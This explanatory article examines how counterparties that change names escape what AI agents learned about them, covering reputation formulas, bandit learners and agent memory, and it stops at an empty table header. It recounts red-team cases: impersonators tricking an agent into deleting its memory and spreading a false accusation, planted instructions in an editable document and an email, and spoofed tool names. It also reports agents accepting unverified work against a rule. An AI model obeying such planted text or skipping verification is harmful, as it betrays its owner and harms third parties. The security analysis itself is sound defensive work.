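# Identity rotation: how a counterparty that changes its name escapes what an agent has learned about it

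## Names, records and learned trust

Identity rotation means dropping a name with a bad record and continuing under a new one. Economists and computer scientists have studied it since about 2000, often as "whitewashing", because it weakens any market or network whose members choose partners by their past conduct. It now affects AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that plan a task, act, and adjust to the results. Agents have begun to buy data and services from sellers they have never dealt with, and an agent usually records what it learns about a seller under the seller's name.

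### A tool that comes back

Suppose a small investment firm gives an agent a wallet and asks it to value some companies. The agent finds a paid tool named Ferrow Data, which offers hourly share prices at one cent per request. It buys a table of prices and uses them in a valuation. A later check against the exchange's own figures shows that the prices are made up. The agent adds a line to its memory file: "Ferrow Data, false prices, do not use." Ferrow Data appears in its searches several times over the next few weeks, and the agent skips it each time.

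Then the person who runs Ferrow Data registers a new web domain, opens a new wallet, rewrites the product description and lists the same server under the name Linden Quotes. The agent searches its memory for Linden Quotes, finds nothing, and pays another cent for another table of made-up prices.

Both names are fictitious, but such a market exists. A protocol called x402 lets software pay for a single web request. The server replies with a price, the buyer's program repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and an intermediary settles the payment on a blockchain. For *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected records of 66 million such payments from March to August 2026, made by about 163,000 buyers to about 50,000 providers. The median payment was one cent. Anyone can list a service in this market, with any description.

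*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 AI models 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of whom delivered the wrong data, charged twice or quoted more than their list price. Nine of the 12 models fell for a trap at least once, and settled payments stood even if the agent later corrected its answer. The benchmark doesn't test what happens when a known cheat returns under another name, so its results are evidence about the first purchase from Ferrow Data but not the second.

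Ferrow Data sells a counterfeit, a product presented as better or more genuine than it is. A counterparty (whoever the agent deals with) can be a counterfeit too. The agent could detect Ferrow Data's counterfeit because share prices are easy to compare with another source. Other counterfeits are harder to detect. *SINGED* (2026) defines a "functional counterfeit" as a tool whose outputs match those of the genuine tools on the test inputs, but which triggers a forbidden event when run. An agent that judges tools by their output alone would record a success. An agent must therefore detect cheating before it can learn to avoid the cheat, and everything below assumes that it has done so.

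### Operator, identifier and record

The sentence "Ferrow Data cheated us" conflates three things. The operator is the person, firm or program that controls the tool and takes the money. The identifier is the label the agent uses to recognise the tool, such as a display name, an account number, a web domain or a cryptographic key. The record is whatever people or programs have stored under that label, from one line in a memory file to thousands of public ratings.

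Operators, identifiers and display names do not match up one to one. An operator can hold any number of identifiers, and two operators can use the same display name. A2A, Google's protocol for messages between agents, does not guarantee that an agent's name is unique, and a rebranding can change the name. *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a duplicate name can make the host software send a task to the wrong agent. An honest firm that rebrands also leaves its record behind, so a name change does not prove bad intent.

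An identifier can also pass from one operator to another. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries, on Ethereum and related blockchains, in which agents receive numbered identities and clients leave ratings. As Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, each identity is a transferable token. The ratings are attached to the agent's number, so a buyer of the token acquires a track record that somebody else earned. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) distinguish "protocol identity", the registry entry, from "economic identity", the party that profits and could bear a penalty. They note that ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity.

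Rotation cuts the link between an operator and its record. The operator of Ferrow Data doesn't need to delete or dispute the agent's note, because the note is attached to a name. The note stays in the memory file and remains true, but the agent can connect it to the operator only while the operator keeps using that name. A more durable record therefore doesn't solve the problem by itself. The ERC-8004 registry never erases a rating (a client who withdraws one only marks it as withdrawn), but an operator can still leave its whole history behind by registering again.

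An operator that changes its name loses its good history along with the bad. Gatta and colleagues describe a record by its level (how favourable the ratings are) and its maturity (how much evidence supports them), because a high score from three customers attracts less business than the same score from three thousand. An operator gives up both when it takes a new name, though Ferrow Data had little of either to lose.

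### Two sources of learned trust

Learned trust is an agent's estimate of how a counterparty will behave, drawn from past outcomes or from other parties' ratings. It is only one kind of trust. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between trust based on direct knowledge of who the counterparty is, trust based on a third party's word, and trust inferred from behaviour. The firm's agent has no direct knowledge of who runs Ferrow Data, so it has to rely on the outcomes of its own purchases or on other buyers' reports.

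An agent's own experience is the more dependable source, but it is slower to build. *Trust No Tool* (2026) observes that an agent usually cannot inspect the inside of an external tool and can only infer from repeated dealings whether the tool is sound. Each inference requires at least one purchase. The agent must also consult what it has stored, and agents do not always do so, even when every name stays the same. In one of the traps set by Chen and colleagues, a seller asked for a second payment for data that the agent had already bought. The agent could check its own purchase history, yet across all models the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

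Shared ratings spare the agent the first bad purchase. A system that collects, distributes and aggregates feedback about participants' past behaviour is a reputation system, in the definition by Resnick and colleagues that Prost (2026) cites in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*. The ERC-8004 registry is a bare example. A program that wants a score for agent number *a* asks for a summary, and the registry returns a plain average:

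S(*a*) = (sum of the ratings filed under *a*) ÷ (number of ratings filed under *a*)

The program may restrict the sum to certain reviewers or topics. The formula doesn't include the operator, so if one person controls agents 501 and 502, a hundred complaints about 501 don't change the score of 502.

So both sources are lookups by identifier. The agent searches its memory for "Linden Quotes", or asks a registry for the ratings of whatever number Linden Quotes has obtained, and in both places it finds an empty entry. The average above is undefined for an agent without ratings, since it divides zero by zero. The agent can then use only starting trust, the trust it gives to any identifier without a record. Pooling the experience of many buyers does not fix this, because a search for Linden Quotes will not find warnings filed under Ferrow Data, however many there are. Pooling may even give the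 operator more reason to rotate, since a bad name that every buyer can look up is less useful to the operator than one that a single buyer remembers. In their glossary, Reid and colleagues describe a reputation system as "depending on persistent identity to function". A persistent identity is one that its operator cannot easily abandon and replace.

### Sybil attacks, impersonation and cheating before exit

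Three other practices resemble rotation, and operators often combine them with it. They call for different remedies.

A Sybil attack is one operator running many identifiers at the same time as if they were independent parties. The operator of Linden Quotes might open twenty wallets and have each post a glowing review. ERC-8004 blocks reviews from an agent's own registered owner, but not from a freshly funded wallet. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of posting a rating at between a quarter of a cent and about five cents, depending on the blockchain. They grouped reviewers whose wallets trace back to the same first source of money, and flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as Sybils this way. Shared funding is circumstantial evidence, but the repeated scores and templates they found in the largest groups support the same conclusion. Rotation needs only one live name at a time, and its purpose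 is to escape a bad record rather than manufacture a good one. An operator can combine the two, as in the simulated market of *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), where one deceptive operator runs several sellers and replaces each as its rating sinks.

Impersonation is the use of someone else's identifier to gain the trust placed in them. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester changed their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent compared the user ID, which stays constant when a display name changes, and refused. The tester then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no access to the earlier conversation or the suspicions it had noted there. The agent accepted the tester as its owner and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and hand over administrator access.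 Ordinary programming errors can also allow impersonation. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, software for running agents, used to check senders on one chat service against a list of approved people by either fixed ID or display name, so any user who took the name "alice" could pass as the approved Alice.

An impersonator tries to use a name that already belongs to someone with a good record. Requiring proof that a sender controls the name "alice" prevents this. The same check doesn't stop an operator from switching to a name with no record, because the operator legitimately controls the new name, as the operator of Linden Quotes does.

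The remaining practice needs no second name. A seller who plans to leave the market can cheat on the last few sales, because a bad record cannot hurt someone with no sales to come. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cabral and Hortaçsu which found that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. Some of those sellers may already have been failing, with late parcels and poor stock, so the rise may not be due to planned cheating alone. Permanent names would not prevent this last-minute fraud, because the bad record would be attached to the right party but too late. New names that are easy to get make the problem worse, because they let an operator cheat, leave and come back to do it again.

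### From auction sites to software agents

The problem took its present form when strangers began to trade and share files over the internet. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, observed that changing one's identity online "may require just a few keystrokes". In one of their examples, eBay carried members' feedback over when they changed their names, but a member could register again with another email address and leave the old comments behind. In another, a woman won sympathy in an online support group for eating disorders with an invented illness. When the members found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, was expelled again, and joined another. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players can't tell someone with a new identifier from a real newcomer, so they distrust newcomers. Friedman and Resnick proved that no such community can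 avoid most of the resulting loss.

File-sharing networks had the same problem, but no company ran the accounts. EigenTrust, a reputation scheme from 2003, has each computer on the network rate the others it has dealt with, then combines the ratings, giving more weight to those from trusted computers. To break up groups that rate one another highly, it relies on a set of computers trusted in advance. Prost also recounts John Douceur's 2002 result that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can rule out Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions.

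Software agents make the old problem worse mainly because they can create new identities easily and quickly. A person who opened a second eBay account in 2001 still had to fill in the form and write the listings. A program can do both, in bulk. On Ethereum, Xiong and colleagues counted 446 transactions that created 15,607 agent identities, nearly half of all those registered there by mid-May 2026, with as many as 182 in a single transaction. Bulk registration often has an innocent explanation. One account associated with a platform named Nookplot created 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. The counts are therefore better evidence of how easy registration is than of how many operators are dishonest. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which covers more blockchains, found 386,665 registered identities on 3 August 2026. On Moltbook, a social network for agents,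 security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues.

A person who suspects a shop can fall back on brand names, written reviews and the law, but Ramji and colleagues point out that an autonomous agent has no efficient access to these. Paying an outside evaluator to check each delivery also makes little sense when the evaluator may set a minimum of a dollar and the typical purchase costs a cent. The firm's agent is left with its own notes and other buyers' ratings, both filed under the name that the operator of Ferrow Data has just given up.

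## How a new name returns the estimate to its starting point

An agent that writes the note "Ferrow Data, false prices, do not use" rules out that seller after one bad purchase. This suits a tool that invents its data, but many sellers are only unreliable, and an agent that dropped every seller after one faulty delivery would soon have none left. Trust systems therefore usually keep a number for each seller that rises with good outcomes and falls with bad ones.

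### The Beta rule

In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed a way of computing this number that agent software still uses. The agent keeps two counts for each identifier, *a* for good outcomes and *b* for bad ones, and its trust in that identifier is

trust = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

The starting counts of good and bad outcomes determine how much an agent trusts a stranger. Jøsang and Ismail start both counts at 1, so a stranger scores 0.5, and a seller with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 8/10.

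The rule is named after the Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each rate of good behaviour is, given the two counts. Trust is the average of that curve. The curve narrows as the counts grow, so a new outcome changes trust less when the record is long. If the starting counts are 2 good and 1 bad, a single bad outcome lowers trust in a stranger from 0.67 to 0.50, but lowers trust in a seller with 97 good outcomes only from 0.99 to 0.98.

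Each time the agent meets a seller, it goes through the same steps:

1. It looks up the seller's identifier. If it finds no record, it opens one with the starting counts.
2. It computes the trust and deals only if the result reaches a threshold.
3. After a deal, it adds one to *a* if the outcome was good, or one to *b* if it was bad.

Suppose the investment firm's agent uses starting counts of 2 and 1 and buys while trust is at least 0.5. Ferrow Data always delivers false prices, and the agent always finds out afterwards. Trust begins at 2/3, or 0.67, and the agent buys. It falls to 2/4, or 0.50, and the agent buys again. Then it falls to 2/5, or 0.40, and the agent refuses after that. Over 100 meetings, Ferrow Data makes two sales.

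Now suppose the operator takes a new name after every second sale. Each time, the lookup finds no record, the agent opens one at 0.67, and two more sales follow. The operator makes all 100 sales using 50 names. The agent calculates every estimate correctly and learns 50 times that a seller is bad, but only when the operator has no further use for that name.

Jøsang and Ismail knew of this gap. Their design assumes that "no agent can change identity", and in their conclusion they leave the problem to outside authentication. According to the survey *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), most trust schemes give newcomers an arbitrary or neutral starting score, and some don't address how to score them.

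### A limit on losses per name

The Beta rule does guarantee something. Write *a*₀ and *b*₀ for the starting counts and *t* for the threshold. A seller that always cheats gets *k* deals under one name, where

*k* = (*a*₀ ÷ *t* − *a*₀ − *b*₀, rounded down) + 1

or none if this comes out negative. With the firm's settings, 2 ÷ 0.5 − 2 − 1 is 1, so *k* is 2. The number of meetings doesn't appear in the formula. A seller that keeps its name gets two deals out of 100 meetings and two out of 10,000, so the agent's loss per meeting shrinks towards nothing.

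With *N* names the limit is *k* × *N*. The agent's settings fix *k*, but the operator chooses *N*. If new names are free, the operator can use a new one at every meeting, and the loss per meeting never shrinks.

A seller can also mix good deals with bad ones. At the firm's settings the agent deals as long as *a* is at least as large as *b*, so under any one name the bad deals can outnumber the good by at most two. To keep cheating under a single name, an operator must therefore deliver almost one sound product for every false one, a requirement that renaming removes. This limit applies to the number of deals and not their value, so a seller could earn good marks on one-cent sales and then cheat on a large one. For this reason, Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions.

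### Why faster learning does not cure it

An obvious response is to make the agent more suspicious. The table keeps the threshold at 0.5 and changes only the starting counts.

| Starting counts (good, bad) | Trust in a stranger | Trust after one bad deal | Bad deals per name | Names needed to cheat 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2 | 50 |
| 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 | 100 |
| 1, 2 | 0.33 | no deal takes place | 0 | cannot cheat |

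Changing the starting counts from (2, 1) to (1, 1) halves the loss per name but doesn't reduce the total loss if names are free, because the operator renames after every sale instead of every second one and still makes 100 sales. Starting at (1, 2) reduces the loss to zero, but only because the agent refuses every stranger. Since the counts change only after a deal, an honest newcomer's estimate stays at 0.33 permanently.

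Giving bad outcomes more weight has the same limit. If one bad deal counted as ten, the first would lower trust from 0.67 to 2/13, or 0.15. But the weight takes effect only once the agent knows the outcome, so no weight can prevent the first bad deal.

In *ReDS*, Akavipat, Al-Ameen and colleagues (2018) found the same minimum in peer-to-peer networks, where computers pass search requests along for one another and a malicious computer can return false results. A learner chose repeatedly between one honest computer and one attacker, which alternated good and bad behaviour to keep up its score. A learner that gave only 1% weight to the latest result let the attacker keep attacking. One that gave the latest result half the weight, and almost always picked the better-scoring computer, suffered exactly one attack however the attacker timed its behaviour. Learning from experience can hardly do better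 than that, but an attacker that changes its name can still attack once under each identity.

Akavipat and colleagues suggest countering attackers that leave and rejoin by giving newcomers a low starting score and keeping the scores of computers that have left. They assume that a computer must return under the same identifier, because a trusted provider issues the identifiers.

### A trust score that blocks bad writers

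*SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the Beta rule to a memory store that several AI agents on one computer share. An agent could write false memories for the others to read, so the software keeps a score for each agent and blocks any agent whose score falls below 0.3 from writing or deleting.

Bhardwaj simulated three situations, each with ten agents performing 200 operations apiece. Every agent started with counts of 2 and 1, which gives a trust score of 0.667. When all ten behaved well, their scores rose to 0.945. When one of the ten wrote false memories throughout, its score ended at 0.048 while the others stayed near 0.95. The hardest case was a "sleeper", an agent that behaved normally for 100 operations and then began to write content that contradicted the store. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, which was low enough to block it.

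That is a good result against an agent that keeps its identifier. The learner also reacts faster than simple counting would. If good and bad operations counted equally, 100 of each would leave the sleeper at 102/203, or about 0.50, so the software must give bad operations more weight. The paper also describes a different update rule, with a starting trust of 1.0, and does not explain how the two are related.

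None of the three situations includes an agent that returns under a new identifier. Under the rule used in the tests, a blocked sleeper that did so would start again with a score of 0.667, more than twice the blocking threshold. The number of false memories it could then write depends on weights that the paper doesn't state for these tests, but we can make a rough estimate from the constant offender's score. If that agent's 200 operations counted equally, each added about 0.19 to its bad count. At that rate, the sleeper could write about 19 false memories under its new identifier before being blocked again.

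In a later version, *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (Bhardwaj, 2026), the trust score also controls how fast memories fade. By default, memories from a source with zero trust fade three times as fast as those from a fully trusted one. By the paper's formula, the sleeper's memories would fade 2.5 times as fast as normal at its score of 0.249, but about 1.7 times as fast at the starting score. A new identifier would therefore make the sleeper's new false memories last longer, as well as letting it write them. The six benchmarks for this version don't test renaming either.

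### Learners that look for the best option

So far, the agent has judged one seller at a time. Often it must choose among several sellers of the same thing, and decide whether to stay with the best one it has found or try others that might be better. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. They measure a learner by its regret, the reward it gives up compared with always choosing the best arm.

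A standard method, UCB1, computes an index for each arm and picks the arm with the highest:

index = average reward so far + √(2 ln *T* ÷ *n*)

Here *T* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is the number of times the learner has tried that arm. The square root is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the learner tries the arm more often.

Suppose that after 100 rounds the agent has bought 93 times from an honest price feed, with an average reward of 0.9, and seven times from Ferrow Data, with an average reward of zero. The honest feed's index is 0.90 + 0.31, or 1.21, and Ferrow Data's is 0 + 1.15, so the agent stays with the honest feed. Then Linden Quotes appears. It is an untried arm, so *n* is zero, the bonus is infinite, and the agent buys from it at once. After one worthless purchase the bonus is still about 3, so the agent buys again. If every purchase is worthless, the agent buys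 seven times in a row before Linden Quotes' index drops below the honest feed's.

This is worse than the Beta example in one respect, because UCB1 leaves a seller that has served it well in order to try a stranger, while the Beta learner accepts a stranger if one turns up.

*Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication* (Shin, Lee and Ok, 2021) proves that under UCB1 a supplier always earns more by registering extra copies of its arms, however many it already has, because the method explores each copy separately. The best regret that any learner can guarantee grows with the number of arms, and with enough poor copies UCB1 can lose a fixed share of the reward in every round. The copies in the paper's model all exist from the start, so this is a Sybil attack rather than rotation, but in both cases the learner has to explore each new label from scratch.

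Their remedy first chooses a supplier, using that supplier's whole record, and then chooses among the supplier's arms. Extra copies of an arm share one allowance of exploration, so a supplier gains nothing by adding them. The method requires the learner to know which supplier owns each arm, and an operator that rotates identities hides this information.

A model in which new arms arrive over time is a closer match to rotation. In *Ballooning Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ghalme, Dhamal and colleagues (2020) studied a learner that may meet one new arm in every round. Standard methods try each arrival, so their regret grows in proportion to time, even if the best arm was there from the first round. Ghalme and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this if the best arm is equally likely to arrive at any moment. If the best arm probably arrives early, a learner can do better by exploring only the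 early arrivals. For the firm's agent, that would mean closing its list of suppliers after a while. The arrivals in this model really are new, whereas the firm's agent can't tell a renamed seller from a new one.

Records of this kind also depend on their labels when the learners are language models. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one passage each and had them answer questions by consulting one another. The same two agents always held the useful passages, and a bandit method helped each agent learn whom to ask. After 40 questions, the researchers ran 40 more, starting with intact records, no records, or records shuffled among the other agents' identifiers. For Qwen3-32B, regret was 49.4 with intact records and 53.3 with either no records or shuffled ones, so records under the wrong identifiers helped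 no more than having none. For Gemma-4-31B-it, the gap between intact and shuffled records was too small to be sure of. Intact records did not clearly improve either model's final answers, so the experiment is evidence only about whom agents consult.

In some systems, a new identifier improves an agent's rank. *Σ-Mem* (Feng, Yang and Poria, 2026) gives each agent a score that rises with correct answers and falls with wrong ones on similar questions. Every score starts at zero, and in one mode the system sends each question to the agent with the highest score. An agent that has mostly been wrong on a kind of question has a score below zero, so a new identifier would lift it above every agent with a negative score on those questions before it had answered anything under the new name.

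### What shared ratings change

Buyers can also pool what they know. Under the Beta rule, Jøsang and Ismail do this by simply adding up the good and bad counts that different buyers report for the same identifier. Suppose 100 buyers, all with the firm's settings, each meet the operator of Ferrow Data ten times. If they keep their records private and the operator keeps its name, each buyer loses two deals, or 200 in all. If they share honest ratings that appear immediately, the whole group loses only two deals, and the shared warning protects 98 buyers who have never dealt with the seller.

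The operator can still make all 1,000 sales by renaming, but shared ratings raise the number of names it needs from five to 500, because each name is good for two sales in total instead of two sales to each of the 100 buyers. One rename, however, now cancels the warning for all 100 buyers. Sharing reduces the number of sales per name but doesn't make new names harder to get, so its value against rotation depends on whether getting a name takes money or effort.

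*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a reputation service for AI agents that collects ratings of tools, data sources and other agents. Cairn uses the Beta rule with starting counts of 1 and 1, then pulls scores with little evidence towards 0.5. By its formula, a tool with 100 fresh ratings of zero would score about 0.02, but the same tool would score 0.5 under an unknown identifier.

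Cairn reports a confidence level with each score. An unrated tool has a confidence of zero, so a buyer can distinguish it from a tool with an average record. By default, Cairn doesn't recommend tools with a confidence below 0.3, which excludes a tool until it has about two full ratings. A program that asks about Linden Quotes by name still receives the 0.5 score and must decide how to interpret it. Cairn also merges trivial variants of one identifier, such as web addresses that differ only in how they sort results. This prevents accidental resets, but it would not connect two unrelated domains.

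Chard and colleagues simulated six kinds of agent, including liars, slanderers, colluding groups and agents that behave well before turning bad. Cairn detected 95% of those that turned bad within the simulated period. None of the six kinds changes its identifier.

The simulations also show that even with sharing, somebody still has to take the first risk. When agents chose partners at random, Cairn identified liars perfectly, scoring 1.00 on a measure that combines missed liars and false accusations. The measure fell to 0.07 when agents dealt only with partners that already had a good score and some evidence behind it, because those agents no longer produced the ratings that would expose a liar.

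Pooling also makes every buyer depend on the honesty of the others. In Cairn's simulations, false accusations were rare while slanderers were a minority, but almost universal once slanderers approached half of the raters. Akavipat and colleagues found that sharing scores did not reduce failures for computers that had just joined a network, although they had expected it to help because those computers had no experience of their own. Sharing increased those computers' failures when a fifth of the network was malicious.

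Cairn's ratings lose half their weight every three days, so that scores keep up with services that improve or decline. This fading moves a bad score back towards the starting point even if the operator keeps its name. By Cairn's formula, a tool with eight fresh ratings of zero scores 0.21, and after nine days without new ratings it scores 0.46. In the simulations, agents that Cairn had flagged received little work until their bad ratings faded. Other agents then began to use them again, and Cairn flagged them a second time.

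## What language-model agents remember, and under which label

The Beta rule needs only two counts for each seller. An agent built on a language model usually stores sentences instead, and it must retrieve the right one before it can act on it.

Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text, and a bad purchase afterwards does not change them. When the investment firm's agent encounters Ferrow Data a second time, it runs on the same model as it did the first time, so anything it has learned since then must be in the text the model reads.

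### Where an agent keeps a lesson

During a task, what an agent learns about a counterparty can stay in its context, the text the model reads before each reply. The context consists of the model's instructions, the conversation so far and the results from tools. Its length is limited, and each new session starts with a new context. The software around the model can keep a lesson for longer by storing notes and copying some of them into later contexts.

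*MemLineage* (2026), a paper on protecting agent memory, describes how agents usually store and retrieve notes. The software writes a note when the user asks for one, and the agent writes one when it decides an observation is worth keeping. Before a later turn, a search selects a limited number of notes to add to the prompt. OpenClaw works much like this. According to *Agents of Chaos*, its agents have a file of long-term memories, daily logs and a tool that searches these files by meaning. Before OpenClaw shortens a long context, it also prompts the agent to save important information.

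Whether the search matches keywords or compares meanings, a search for "Linden Quotes" is unlikely to find the note about Ferrow Data. A search for the product may find it, because the note mentions prices. But the agent then reads "Ferrow Data, false prices, do not use" while considering a seller called Linden Quotes, and nothing in the note connects the two.

The name in a note can greatly change what an agent does with it. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this with agents that serve several people from one shared memory. The researchers replaced a user's login for one app with another person's valid login and varied only the wording of the note. Agents used the other person's account in 92 of 305 runs when the note described an earlier session without naming the account's owner, but in only one of 305 when every line named the owner. Misuse largely returned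 when the researchers put the current user's name on the other person's login.

So these agents paid close attention to names in their notes and took them at face value. The experiment concerned account owners rather than sellers, but an agent with the same habit would heed a warning about Ferrow Data without applying it to Linden Quotes.

### How the lesson fails to return

A lesson about a counterparty can fail to reach the agent in four ways:

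- The counterparty has a new name, and the agent finds nothing under it.
- The agent meets the counterparty in a new channel or session, where it cannot see what it learned before.
- The agent never wrote a note.
- The agent wrote a note, but its search does not return it.

Identity rotation is the first of these. The other three can let a cheat back in under its old name.

Missing notes are probably common, because agents often accept false results without objecting. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models corrupted results from a web search, a code-running tool and another language model. On average, the agents adopted the corrupted results more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. Some questioned a result in their reasoning, or even stated the correct answer, but an agent that still uses the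 false result has no failure to record.

Searches also return the wrong notes. In one study, So and colleagues stored 763 past logins from 99 users and searched them by similarity, using the current user's name and the task as the query. For 84.7% of the apps that the tasks needed, the top five notes included another person's login. A warning about a seller can similarly be left out of the top results if other notes that mention a similar product rank higher.

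Even a record that reaches the agent may have little effect. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, had small models answer mathematics and programming questions after seeing the answers of two peers. In five earlier rounds, one peer had always been right and the other always wrong. The researchers then reversed the roles, so the peer with the good record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on the record should have followed that peer and lost most of its accuracy.

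That mostly did not happen. With peers that gave only their answers to the mathematics questions, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell from 73.0% to 62.2%, and that of Llama 3.2-3B rose from 43.2% to 51.4%. The models evidently relied more on judging the current answers than on the peers' histories. Having the model write a profile of each peer from the history alone, before seeing the new question, raised an untrained Qwen model's accuracy on the programming questions from 50.0% to 75.7%. Zhou and colleagues report near-perfect results for frontier models with their method. However, an agent that makes better use of such profiles also loses more when a peer returns under a name that has no profile.

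### The impostor in a new channel

*Agents of Chaos* describes how an agent learned to distrust someone and then lost what it had learned. Twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to mislead a group of OpenClaw agents. One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris. A tester repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash identified the requests as suspicious, refused to deal with the tester any further and said such requests should go to Chris.

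The tester then posed as Chris on Discord. This failed in the same channel but worked in a new private one, where Ash could not see its earlier suspicions. There, Ash inferred from the display name and tone that it was talking to its owner. It followed the tester's instructions to delete files that held its memory, tool settings and records of dealings with people.

This case combines impersonation with lost memory, so it isn't pure rotation. The tester used a trusted name instead of a new one, and the agent could no longer see what it had learned. The tester's user ID was the same in both channels, so a warning about that ID could have stopped the attack if Ash had stored it in a file it read in every session.

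As a related remedy, *Agents of Chaos* suggests writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's standing instructions. The agent could then tell in any Discord channel that the tester was not Chris. This is harder when an agent works across several platforms, and it would not identify a banned person who opens a new account and claims to be a stranger.

A tester later used the same impersonation of Chris to damage someone else's reputation, telling Ash that a person called Haman Harasha was planning violence and asking it to spread the word. Ash sent the accusation to its full mailing list, and other participants were asking about it within minutes. An agent that trusts the wrong source can create a bad record for someone who did nothing wrong.

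These cases show that such failures can occur, but not how often they do. Several researchers tried and failed to pose as an owner before one of them succeeded. *Agents of Chaos* notes that its set-up departed from OpenClaw's security recommendations, which advise against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's channels.

### A new partner under an old name

Rotation puts a known party behind an unknown name. Conversely, a stranger can take over a name that the agent already trusts.

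In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) created this situation with pairs of agents named Alice and Bob. Each agent checked a piece of code, then decided whether to accept the other's work. A rule allowed acceptance only after reading the other agent's complete log. But the logs ran to at least 2,000 characters, and the agents could exchange only two rounds of 200 characters, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject the work. Accepting usually earned points, and over several rounds many pairs began to accept each other's work based on a summary.

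Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono stopped the reward and wiped one agent's memory, creating a new partner with the old partner's name. The other agent kept its memory and didn't know about the change. When both agents ran on GPT-6-Luna, the agent that kept its memory accepted unverified work from the new partner in 107 of 146 verdicts (73%), while the new partner accepted none. In a second version, Cahyono told the remembering agent, in a notice that used the partner's old name (Alice or Bob), that the partner was a new agent with no memory of their earlier work. The remembering agent still accepted unverified work in 106 of 146 verdicts (73%), and it never mentioned the replacement in the reasons it gave.

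Trust earned with one partner therefore passed to a stranger with the same name. Whether the name caused this is less certain, because Cahyono never gave the new partner a different one. An agent that kept track of who was behind the name should have become more careful after the notice. Cahyono's own interpretation is that the agent had come to believe that summaries were good enough, in which case it would have accepted them from anybody. The new partner's conduct did have some effect. Without the notice, the remembering agent accepted summaries less often beside a partner who followed the rule than it had beside its former partner, where the rate was 88%.

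Without a notice, the remembering agent accepted 99% of the new partner's work when it ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 56% when it ran on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the other two models in the experiment. Wiping both agents' memories ended the practice in all three models, so it came from the stored history and not from the weights. The results also suggest that a general lesson, such as "summaries are enough", can outlast a change of partner, unlike a lesson about one named party.

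*ClawSafety* (2026) has more direct evidence that a known name matters, because it varied the name. In its tests, an agent worked through a long conversation in a simulated office and then read an email with hidden instructions to give away confidential items. The agent leaked all 40 items when its colleagues had names and the email seemed to come from one of them, but 19 when the researchers replaced the names with job titles and left the malicious text unchanged. Attacks also worked more often after longer conversations. Their success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 50.0% after 10 turns and 77.5% after 64, which *ClawSafety* attributes partly to what the agent had learned about its colleagues by then.

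A label can also stay the same while its contents change. In another case from *Agents of Chaos*, a tester persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory file. The tester could still edit the document, and later added special days when Ash was to behave in certain ways. On one of these days, Ash tried to make other agents shut down. It also removed members from the server after the tester added a list of banned people. Ash's memory entry did not need to change, because it contained only the link.

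Both kinds of change harm an agent that relies on old experience without checking it. *Experience Rot* (2026) tests for this weakness by changing the environment while keeping the agent's stored experience fixed. It also cites work by Ye in which agents kept using a group of tools that had become unreliable.

### Names, descriptions and inputs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An agent searching for a tool sees the name, plain-language description and schema (a list of accepted inputs) that the tool's server advertises. Tool names must be unique within a server, but different servers can use the same name. The server's operator writes all of these fields, and MCP doesn't require proof of the operator's identity.

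Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, measured how a tool's name, description and schema affect whether an agent chooses it. A trusted server offered a tool that fetched and stored a dataset, and an attacker's server offered a rival tool. The rival had either the same name or an unrelated one. Its description was unrelated, an exact copy, or a version of the original with added claims of official approval and security. Its schema either did or did not accept the inputs that the task required. They ran each of the 12 combinations 50 times with each of five models.

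For six of the combinations, the table gives the percentage of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool. The number in brackets is the percentage in which it asked the user instead.

| Name | Description | Inputs fit the task | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
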